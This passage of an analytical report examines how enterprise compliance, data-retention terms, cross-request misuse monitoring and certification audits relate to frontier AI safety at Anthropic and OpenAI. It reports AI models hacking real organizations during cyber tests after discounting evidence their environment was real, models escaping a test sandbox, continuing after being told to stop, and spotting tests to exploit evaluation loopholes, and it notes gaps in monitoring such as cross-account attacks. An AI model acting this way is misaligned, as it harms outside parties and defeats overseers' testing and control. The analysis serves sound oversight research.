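Customers who chose `provider_data_share` in June don't have to change anything, because the old mode still unlocks every model that needs `aws_review`. AWS recommends switching anyway, and a careful compliance officer would, because AWS promises only that it doesn't share data "today" and the old setting still records the customer's consent to sharing.

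### What customers objected to

Besides the loss of Bedrock's neutrality, Farris had more practical complaints. If Anthropic could read prompts, it became a sub-processor, a supplier's supplier that handles personal data. A European customer would have to amend its data contracts, update its list of sub-processors and check its legal basis for each use of the model. AWS had given customers' lawyers no time to do this work.

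Security teams had no warning either. Farris pointed out that a single command could start data sharing for a whole account, and that AWS recorded the change in a different log from the one most customers' security tools monitored. He also noted that, when the models launched, AWS's documentation didn't mention the policy for blocking data sharing.

This episode counts against the idea that labs learned careful habits from the clouds. AWS had sold to banks for years, yet it released a major change to its data terms without telling the people responsible for those terms.

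Hospitals had a legal problem with sharing patients' details with Anthropic. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ had health data and a HIPAA contract with AWS, but couldn't lawfully share the data with Anthropic without a HIPAA contract there too. The move to `aws_review` should have solved most of this, since the data now stays with AWS. Customers who have a HIPAA contract with Anthropic still have to check which configurations that contract covers for these models.

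A German user called the June terms "a deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree. Farris raised the CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data that American companies hold abroad. Letting AWS do the review doesn't remove that worry, because Amazon is American too, and prompts are completely protected only if nobody stores them.

Anonymous comments are weak evidence of what large companies did, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic lost an independent evaluation because of a measure meant to make the model safer, though the evaluation would have tested the model's abilities rather than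 its dangers.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. But it considered the data essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, and it has said that it didn't want the data for training. Neither the clouds nor their customers wanted the rule, so the best explanation for it is Anthropic's own view of the danger.

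### OpenAI keeps zero retention

On 19 August, a week after Anthropic's report, OpenAI instead promised to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. It added that an AI agent might itself cause harm during a long task, for instance by continuing after being told to stop.

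OpenAI's solution is to let software, but not its staff, read the prompts. A customer with zero data retention stores the prompts on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which OpenAI would store the prompts itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. Automated systems look for patterns in related requests. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the type of activity and its severity.

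OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the customer, who may then share the underlying text to explain or appeal. The ban on human review has one exception. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as such and lets staff examine them.

When OpenAI previewed the system, it was testing it with a few customers. It planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. The technical details weren't yet public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted. It is unclear how far the rollout has progressed since then.

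### Anthropic lets customers hold the data

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that businesses generally understood the reasons for the June rule, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that came with data retention. To let another company hold sensitive data, they had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Many also had rules about who could see legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their own staff were already cleared to see them.

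Anthropic opened a public beta on 23 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

1. A customer sends Claude a prompt, and the existing safety systems check that request by itself.
2. The prompt and the output go into the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer can encrypt them with its own keys. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
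3. Automated systems read the stored traffic and look for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or signs that someone has stolen a password.
4. If they find something, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or outputs.
5. The customer's security team reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

When AWS or Google runs Claude, that company also runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves its cloud. Customers don't pay Anthropic for EFS, but they pay for the storage.

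| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Customer; OpenAI is developing a version that it hosts | Customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What reads the prompts | Automated systems | Automated systems, which AWS or Google runs if it runs the model |
| Who reads the flags | Customer in full; OpenAI sees type and severity | Customer, who reports back to Anthropic |
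| Latest known state | Tests with early customers, August 2026 | Public beta, November 2026 |

Anthropic was probably working on its design before OpenAI's preview. It worked with more than a hundred customers, which it could hardly have done in the thirteen days between that preview and its own announcement. The customers included members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks. According to Help Net Security, eight of the group's members had spent months on the design. Competition may still have hurried the announcement. Bloomberg reported Anthropic's plans the day after OpenAI's post, before Anthropic was ready to present them.

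The banks seem to have influenced the result more than the cloud providers did. Anthropic names its three cloud partners as collaborators, but the reasons it gives for the design all come from customers' needs. It also applied the June rule to both direct and cloud customers, then offered both the same way to avoid it. This fits the view that businesses' demands would have reached the lab even without a cloud provider in between.

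EFS depends on storage that customers control, encryption with their own keys, access policies and audit logs. Cloud companies were selling these to banks long before anyone worried about AI agents attacking networks, so the banks already knew how to use them. Compliance tools clearly support a frontier safeguard here, although they belong to the clouds and their customers, not to the lab.

### Does anything get lost?

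Customers give up some privacy with EFS, although Anthropic presents it as combining the privacy of ZDR with state-of-the-art detection of misuse. Under the old form of ZDR, a thief who broke into the lab or the cloud company would have found no prompts to steal. With EFS, prompts are stored, even if the customer owns the store, and software that someone else runs must be able to decrypt and read them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" and "our systems can't see it" are different promises.

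Courts can also demand stored data. In *The New York Times*' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Neither lab has explained whether a court could demand logs stored on a customer's servers in a case against the lab.

The effect on safety depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief has stolen an employee's password, the employer wants to know, and is better placed than Anthropic to find out what happened because it can ask the employee. The same goes for an AI agent that breaks into an internal database to finish its task. In these cases, the customer's security team may do a better job than a lab reviewer who knows nothing about the company.

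If a customer is doing something harmful, the alert goes to the organization causing the harm. Anthropic offers EFS only to eligible organizations, and a large bank is less likely to be building a weapon than an anonymous account holder. But a smaller company could pass the checks and then ignore its alerts. OpenAI would at least see the category and severity of each alert without relying on the customer. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens when a customer receives a Safety Case and does nothing.

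The reviewers may also lack the right knowledge. A bank's security staff know the signs of a stolen password, but probably can't tell whether a series of biology questions is dangerous. They also need time to read the alerts, and Help Net Security warned security chiefs that they now had to staff the queue themselves.

Attacks that involve several companies are even harder to detect. Pogorelec cites a report that Anthropic published in September about an operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. If attackers ran such an operation through the Claude accounts of several companies, each company would see only its own part. Anthropic says effective detection has to connect activity across accounts, but it hasn't explained how EFS would do so when the accounts belong to different customers,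 each with its own storage. The alerts contain no prompts, so Anthropic could perhaps pool them, as OpenAI could with its signals.

Anthropic also accepted a temporary gap in monitoring. From 1 September, twelve weeks after the June rule took effect, it offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready, and it later included Fable 5.2. For customers who took the offer, Anthropic kept only its checks on individual requests, which it had called insufficient for sophisticated attacks.

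Anthropic limited the arrangement to customers' own internal business applications, though some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their customers. The usage policy still applies, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. It may have reasonably judged that a well-known bank posed little danger for a few months. Even so, it set aside a safeguard to meet a compliance requirement. Anthropic's claim in August that the data was essential is hard to reconcile with the offer it made a few weeks later, unless it meant essential for customers it knew less well.

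### EFS in late November

The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, both ways of buying Claude on AWS, and Claude on Google Cloud. Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft Foundry was still "coming soon", so a bank that buys Claude through Azure has to wait longer than one that uses AWS. Eligible customers can keep their temporary ZDR during the transition.

Customers have mostly praised EFS for leaving data in their custody. Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at the American bank Wells Fargo, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." A bank can confirm custody from its own storage and access logs, but it can't easily check whether the detection works, because a missed attack produces no alert.

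Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor Pogorelec's account of the beta gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. In early September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reported that neither lab had published an independent audit of its design. A willing customer could let testers hide harmless imitations of split-up attacks in its normal traffic. The testers could then compare how many EFS caught, how many the lab's own reviewers caught under the June rule, and how many the single-request checks caught.

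Testers would also have to vary the time between the steps of an attack. Anthropic says its systems look at a "rolling window" of traffic but doesn't say how long the window is, so testers would need to keep spacing the steps further apart until the systems failed to detect them.

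## Do certified controls protect against frontier risks?

Banks are willing to send a lab their data partly because outside auditors have checked its access controls. Labs also cite these audits when they discuss much larger dangers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the company's certifications alongside its pre-release tests and its research on emergent risks, and says the certifications provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". Whether that claim is fair depends on what the auditors examine, and in which systems.

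### How the audits work

A company that wants a SOC 2 report chooses the system that the auditor will examine, and writes the description of it. These reports are usually confidential, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published one. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) concerns the platform on which it runs its tests, and the work went roughly like this:

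1. METR's managers chose the system. They included the servers that run the tests and the stored results, but left out the areas where developers try out code.
2. They chose security as the only subject. They could have added availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing.
3. They listed METR's commitments, such as restricting access, scanning for weaknesses and encrypting data, and the controls meant to fulfil them.
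4. An accounting firm, Insight Assurance, gave its opinion on whether those controls would be enough if they worked.

This was a Type 1 report, so the firm considered only the design of the controls, as of 1 August 2025. For a Type 2 report, it would also have sampled records. For example, METR reviews its employees' access rights every quarter, so an auditor could ask for the records of two reviews and check that people who had changed jobs lost the access they no longer needed.

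The auditor gave no opinion on AWS, which hosts the platform. It assumed that AWS has suitable controls, and METR checks this by reading AWS's audit reports at least once a year. The auditor also had no reason to examine whether METR's tests would detect a dangerous model.

An ISO 27001 certifier looks at how a company manages security risks. The company decides which parts of its business to include, lists what could go wrong there, and chooses whether to reduce each risk or accept it. It then explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The certifier reads these documents, checks that staff follow them, and returns every year until the certificate expires after three years. A lab could conclude that it can't keep out a foreign intelligence service, record that a senior manager accepts the risk, and still conform to the standard.

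ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI. A company needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, and assessments of how its systems could affect individuals and society. Anthropic also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements of its certification. But the company chooses the tests, and the standard sets no level of dangerous capability at which the company must stop. A lab could find that its model gives some help with making a pathogen, record this in the impact assessment, name someone to manage the risk, and release the model.

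### Which systems the audits cover

OpenAI publishes more than Anthropic does about which products its audits cover. Its SOC 2 report covers eight business products, including its coding assistant, Codex, and six of the eight also come under both of its main ISO security and privacy certificates. When OpenAI announced the ISO 27001 certificate, it named only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, so it has either widened the scope since then or described it more loosely in the product list.

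Anthropic's list of certifications is explicitly about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API. In the certificate from the Texas Department of Information Resources, "production environment" means the servers that handle customers' requests, not those staff use for development and testing. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an industry registry's entry for Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate, explains the standard but does not give the certificate's scope.

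| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Eight business products, including the API | Production environment for Claude Enterprise and the API |
| ISO 27001 | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu; the 2026 product list has more | Commercial products; no detailed scope found |
| ISO 42001 | "Consumer and business AI products and models" | No detailed scope found |
| Training clusters and research systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
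| Unreleased models | Not mentioned, though "models" could include them | Not mentioned |

Only the ISO 42001 scope, as OpenAI words it, clearly covers models as well as the services built on them. But ISO 42001 also requires the least protection against theft of model weights.

An auditor can have tested some of a system's defences even if the system isn't on these public lists. For example, if a lab's researchers and the staff who run its API log in through the same service, an auditor who tests that service also tests part of the research systems' defences. The full reports may make this clear, but outsiders can't read most of them.

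The API can't run a model without its weights, so the audited production servers almost certainly hold copies of released models. Researchers also work with copies, often of newer and more capable models. A thief needs only one copy and would steal whichever was easiest to reach. An auditor who finds the production servers well guarded has learned little about the security of the other copies.

METR is more direct about unreleased models than either lab. It classes their "performance, identity, or existence" as sensitive data from its collaborators, and has protected this data by using code names and keeping information within small teams. METR has about 30 staff and doesn't sell the platform. Labs that let it test secret models have an interest in its security, which may be why it paid for an audit. If so, this compliance practice spread through safety testing rather than through cloud sales.

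### How strong a thief?

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 don't specify how capable an attacker a company must be able to stop. RAND's 2024 study "Securing AI Model Weights" defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a lab could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur, working for a few days | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker, working for a few weeks | $10,000 |
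| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber agency, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | $1 billion |

RAND thought that reaching level 5 would take years and probably need help from national security agencies. There is no simple conversion between RAND's security levels and a certificate. A company at level 2 and a company at level 4 could both pass a SOC 2 audit, and their customers would receive very similar documents.

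Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also specifies which attackers its security should stop. The October 2024 version set a security standard called ASL-3 for models above certain capability thresholds. The standard was meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most other thieves, but not states that specifically targeted Anthropic. In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard was meant to stop, and about a week later it applied the standard to Claude Opus 4. That puts the goal somewhere around RAND's level 3, and lower for insiders.

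Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls to meet the standard. Many would be familiar to an auditor, such as requiring two people to authorize access to the model weights. A less familiar control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The file containing a large model's weights is enormous, so the limit slows down a thief who has already broken in and gives the lab more time to notice. For example, a hypothetical one-terabyte file would take about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second.

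An auditor could test this limit if Anthropic listed it among its controls. But a company could get a SOC 2 report without such a limit, and most companies have no reason to set one, because customer records are small enough to copy quickly even over a slow connection.

Anthropic's 2024 policy, since revised, also included ordinary compliance practices in its plan for protecting dangerous models. It listed SOC 2 and ISO 42001, along with RAND's study, among the guidance its security programme should follow where appropriate. It also called for an audit that would sample evidence of whether the controls worked, as a Type 2 report does. This is some of the best support for the idea that compliance was useful for frontier safety, but it doesn't show that the clouds brought the method to Anthropic.

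### Where the controls overlap

The table compares what auditors usually look for with what a lab needs to protect against severe risks. The two overlap a good deal in the first four rows and hardly at all in the last four.

| Control | What auditors usually check | What frontier safety needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Access management | Staff have only the access their jobs require, and lose it when they leave | Very few people can reach the weights, and nobody can copy them alone |
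| Logging | The company keeps logs and follows up alerts | Logs from training and test systems, including what AI agents do there |
| Supplier checks | The company assesses its suppliers and reads their audit reports | Suppliers that hold weights or run dangerous tests are as secure as the lab |
| Incident response | A written plan that staff have practised | Plans for stolen weights, or for a model that attacks an outsider |
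| Limits on copying weights out | Nothing specific | Slow connections, alarms and few copies |
| Defence against states | No particular attacker | Defences that have held up against teams imitating state hackers |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Under ISO 42001, that the company assesses its systems | Tests hard enough to reveal the danger, and a decision on what to do about it |
| Alignment tests | Under ISO 42001, that the company checks for intended behaviour | Ways to find out whether a model is deceiving its testers |

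A hospital's auditor and a lab's weight-security team would both want a departing engineer's account closed the same day. They would disagree about a current engineer with good reason to use the weights. Customers are mostly satisfied if the lab trusts that person and logs the access, but RAND's third security level also requires the lab to stop an insider who tries to steal the weights.

Capability and alignment tests are harder to audit because the tests themselves may be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a lab could miss dangerous capabilities before release. An auditor could confirm that the lab ran every test on schedule and with the right approvals, but the results could still fail to show whether the model is safe.

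### Cathedral gets into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 outsiders tested some of the overlapping controls. Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It was working under a programme that allows outside researchers to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, human resources and IT. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

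Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of these systems. But it said the researchers had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The 12 hours evidently don't include that failed attempt. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off the access the same day.

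凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, adds that the researchers could see some business contact details and basic account records belonging to customers and partners. Anthropic says they didn't reach customers' prompts, Claude's answers, source code or model weights. The company informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until its suppliers confirmed a fix.

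The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies, while Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. It sells AI security tools to the government and to companies, so it benefits if people find the result alarming. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, had less to gain. He reviewed Cathedral's draft at the *Post*'s request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company finds connections to outside software difficult to secure, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

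It is unknown whether Anthropic's certified scope included the systems that failed. Its SOC 2 report covers its production environment, which seems to exclude sales and personnel software. But the boundary is often unclear. METR's description of its audited platform, for example, lists Slack, Google's office software and a background-check service among the programs that support it. Nobody has named the software through which Cathedral got in, so even a customer with a copy of Anthropic's report might not be able to tell whether that software was covered.

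If the systems were in scope, Anthropic could still have passed its audits. Auditors check that a company keeps a list of suppliers, assesses them and reads their reports, but a supplier with an excellent report can still have an undiscovered flaw in its software. If the systems were out of scope, customers who relied on the certificates had less protection than they probably assumed, because the systems held some of their contact details.

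If Anthropic is right, the barrier between the business systems and the models held, and Cathedral didn't get near the weights. That is the most important fact for frontier safety. The information stolen from the business systems could still help a more serious attacker. A spy who knows what researchers earn and which models they are discussing has a better idea of whom to bribe and what to ask for.

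Suppliers had already caused a security problem at Anthropic earlier in 2026, when unauthorized users got into Claude Mythos. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors and knowledge from a data breach both played a part. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, because the lab can shut off the access. But the restriction was a frontier safeguard, and managing contractors' accounts carefully is a very ordinary control.

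### Tests that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests. Anthropic had gone back through its records because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

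Cybersecurity tests often ask a model to attack a made-up company on a closed network. These tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude that its surroundings were simulated and had no internet connection, but didn't limit where it could look. A configuration mistake had left the machines connected to the live internet. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the first happened in April. According to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until additional monitoring revealed it.

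Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. Auditors usually check a sample, but an auditor who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 2% chance of including even one of the three. Checking the setup would have worked much better, because anyone who tried to open an outside website from one of the affected machines would have discovered the problem at once.

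This was partly a failure of ordinary controls. Good security teams confirm that a network is closed before they use it, and watch for connections that shouldn't exist. An auditor could easily have asked for evidence of both if the test environment had been in the audit's scope.

The test network was probably not covered by either company's certification audits, though their published scopes are not detailed enough to be sure. Anthropic says the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its internal systems and customer data. The public descriptions of its certificates concern commercial products, and the test machines were part of Irregular's environment. Irregular may have had its own audits, and Anthropic's auditors may have asked how Anthropic chose Irregular as a supplier, but neither would necessarily have included an examination of the network.

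Keeping the tests away from customer data, as a customer's auditor would want, protected Anthropic's customers. It did nothing for the three organizations that Claude attacked, which had no contract that let them demand anything.

The models' behaviour was the other part of the failure. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, and in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* it judged the models' conduct misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A properly closed network would have prevented the harm, but it would also have hidden this tendency until the models had access to the real internet somewhere else. Finding it is a job for alignment testers, and none of the three audits tests for it.

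### Why the basic controls still matter

Despite these failures, the certificates are relevant to severe risks. A lab can't limit the copying of weights unless it knows where every copy is, and it needs a reliable system of accounts to require two people to approve access. RAND's levels are also cumulative, so a lab that can't stop an ordinary criminal can't stop a state either. A foreign agency that can get in through neglected sales software doesn't need to use its expensive methods.

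Cathedral's intrusion supports this. The weak point was supplier management, which SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors already examine, so doing that ordinary work more thoroughly might have helped. Anthropic says that monitoring, a quick response, and the separation of business systems from models went well, and these are ordinary measures too.

Homewood and colleagues similarly note that banks and cloud companies, which have some of the greatest security needs, routinely let private firms check their compliance. Reviewers can create risks because they learn a company's weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but they still think the security benefits of reviews may outweigh the dangers.

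This argument is right about what a lab needs first, but it doesn't show that a certified lab has done more than that. A SOC 2 report should reassure outsiders only a little, though they would be right to worry about a frontier lab that couldn't get one.

### Auditing the safety frameworks themselves

Outsiders could instead check whether labs keep the promises in their frontier safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues describe how such a third-party compliance review could work.

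Suppose a lab's framework commits it to testing, before release, whether each new frontier model could help someone develop biological weapons. To check this, the reviewer would need a list of the models the lab released that year and, for each one, the date of the test, the version tested, the results, and the name of whoever approved the release. The reviewer could also grade how well developed the lab's testing process was, which would suit commitments too vague for a yes-or-no answer.

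A reviewer who saw only policies and organization charts would learn what the lab intended to do. Internal reports would show how managers had put the policies into practice, and interviews could reveal whether staff followed them. For some commitments, the reviewer would have to check the technology itself, for example whether a monitoring system was running and sent its alerts to someone.

Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, consultants, lawyers, security auditors, AI auditors and model evaluators as possible reviewers. The evaluators include METR, where one of the paper's authors works. Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of the review, and for all but the simplest they suggest combining accountants, who know how to test evidence and stay independent, with evaluators, who know what a dangerous capability looks like.

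| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and a model evaluator | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public statements and organization charts | Internal documents and interviews too | Everything, including technical systems |
| Method | Framework as written | A short list of checks | A full list of checks |
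| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the lab falls short | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the lab chooses | Every year | Every year |

The public would learn less from the minimalist version than a customer learns from a SOC 2 report, because the lab wouldn't have to reveal the result. In the other two versions, a bad finding could delay a model's release or development, which would be much better evidence of a compliance culture than any certificate.

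Labs have reason to fear that a reviewer with that much access will leak their secrets, and ordinary compliance can help address that fear. METR's SOC 2 report gives a lab some evidence about how METR limits access to information on unreleased models, though the Type 1 opinion covers only the design of those controls. Without such evidence, a reviewer would have a harder time persuading a lab to open its technical systems.

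Even a comprehensive review would test compliance with the framework, not whether the framework is adequate. The reviewer would have missed Irregular's open network unless the framework or the list of checks had covered the security of test environments. To find such gaps, someone has to assess whether the commitments are good enough.

Progress has been slow. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most such risk management was still voluntary. When Homewood and colleagues wrote in May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to having their compliance reviewed, but there seemed to be no practical guidance on how to conduct the reviews. OpenAI had made a narrower commitment to outside audits of its security controls.

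In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its own models would commit sabotage. METR examined whether Anthropic's reasoning supported its conclusion, which goes further than checking whether staff followed a procedure. Anthropic took part voluntarily, but Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The accountants and evaluators who want that work will have to decide what to test.

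## Did compliance work take attention from frontier safety?

If compliance took attention from frontier safety, then a lab would have done more or better safety work had nobody asked it for audits. Showing that the lab did a lot of compliance work isn't enough to establish this, because a lab could collect every certificate a bank asks for and still test its models thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

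Compliance work could take attention from frontier safety in three ways. Audits could use money and staff that would otherwise go to safety research. Managers could treat certificates as proof of safety and stop asking harder questions. Or customers could decide the order of work, so that engineers build what a bank wants before they build a safeguard.

| Form of diversion | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
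|---|---|---|
| Audits use up money and staff | Safety teams lose people or budget as compliance teams grow | Both grow, or they need different people and equipment |
| Managers take certificates for safety | A manager cites a certificate as a reason to skip a safety test | Managers hold back a model although its certificates are in order |
| Customers set the order of work | The lab delays a safeguard to build something customers want | The lab imposes a safeguard that costs it sales |

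### Money and staff

It is unclear how any of the labs divides its budget or staff between compliance and frontier safety, or how that division changed around its cloud deals. The two are also hard to separate because some work, such as setting up access controls, serves both.

Homewood and colleagues describe what an outside review of a lab's safety framework requires, and a SOC 2 audit requires much the same. The company pays reviewers for their hours, employees sit for interviews, lawyers supervise what the company hands over, and senior managers negotiate the terms. The work takes longer if records are scattered across departments. Some of the work and expense is the same however narrow the review is, so the burden is greatest for small companies. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, so losing a few engineers to evidence-gathering would have affected it far more than it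 would today. If audits ever took significant time from safety research, they probably did so in those early years.

The best-known complaint from a lab's safety staff concerned computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that the team never received the promised share.

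Audits use hardly any computing power, so they can't have taken it from safety research. Leike blamed OpenAI's products in general and didn't single out the ones it sells to businesses. He also listed security and confidentiality among subjects that deserved more of OpenAI's attention. Auditors check both, so he was partly asking for more of the work a compliance department does.

Safeguards against severe risks can be much more expensive than audits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Given how much OpenAI spends on computing, that must be many times what it pays its auditors. Anthropic has said it could put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Neither example suggests that audits left the company short of money for safety.

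Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He based this on how fast capabilities were improving and how difficult alignment remained, and did not cite compliance work as a cause.

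Outside ratings also show no obvious trade-off between compliance and safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) is part of the nonprofit's series rating AI companies' safety practices. In its summer 2025 ratings, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and xAI a D. xAI also has the fewest public certificates, so the lab with the least compliance work got the lowest grade. Three labs prove very little, though, and older labs with more staff tend to have more certificates and do more safety work.

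According to the institute's notes, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard also requires documented compliance when models run in third-party environments, which presumably include the clouds' servers. So a frontier safety standard requires some of the paperwork that comes with selling through a cloud.

### Certificates as reassurance

Labs present certificates as evidence of safety, as Anthropic did with its ISO 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws on severe risks, lists SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification alongside red teaming and penetration tests in its account of how the company secures model weights. The published scopes of those certificates mostly describe products, so a reader could easily overestimate their value as evidence of safety.

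But these are public statements, and the people who wrote them may understand the limits. Evidence that managers were fooled would be something like an email in which an executive calls a test unnecessary because the company has already been audited. The closest example in the testimony about OpenAI is Mira Murati's account of the disputed exemption from joint review with Microsoft, where the justification was a legal opinion rather than an audit.

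The evidence that customers changed the order of work is better. In the dispute over data retention, Anthropic let some businesses go without a monitoring safeguard for weeks while it finished a version they would accept. But Anthropic had imposed the safeguard first, knowing it would cost sales.

### Controls for show

Since at least 1977, sociologists have studied organizations that adopt controls to look respectable. That year, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in "Institutionalized Organizations" that organizations set up the departments and procedures that people around them consider proper, whether or not these help with the work. A school or hospital that lacks them looks irresponsible and may lose money or support. When the procedures get in the way, managers keep them on paper and let the staff work as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and it lasts as long as nobody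 inspects the work too closely.

Later researchers found decoupling in recycling programmes, codes of ethics and executive pay plans. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, applied a similar argument to auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). Since the 1980s, audits had spread to British hospitals, universities and local councils. Power observed that auditors increasingly checked an organization's own system of controls instead of the work itself, so organizations put effort into making themselves easy to audit. The audits reassured the public but did not necessarily improve services such as hospitals.

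Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organization might "decouple", leaving one department to deal with the auditors while everyone else ignored them. Or the audit might "colonize" the organization, as staff gradually shifted their effort toward what auditors could measure.

Decoupling would be fairly harmless for a frontier lab, since a compliance team that nobody listens to can't distract the safety researchers much. Colonization would be worse, and Anthropic's biology tests show how it might happen. By early 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though passing them didn't show that it was high either. A lab that mainly wanted tidy records would have been tempted to keep running the quick tests. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous,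 but the decision to support it counts a little against colonization in Anthropic's case.

### Security tools in American hospitals

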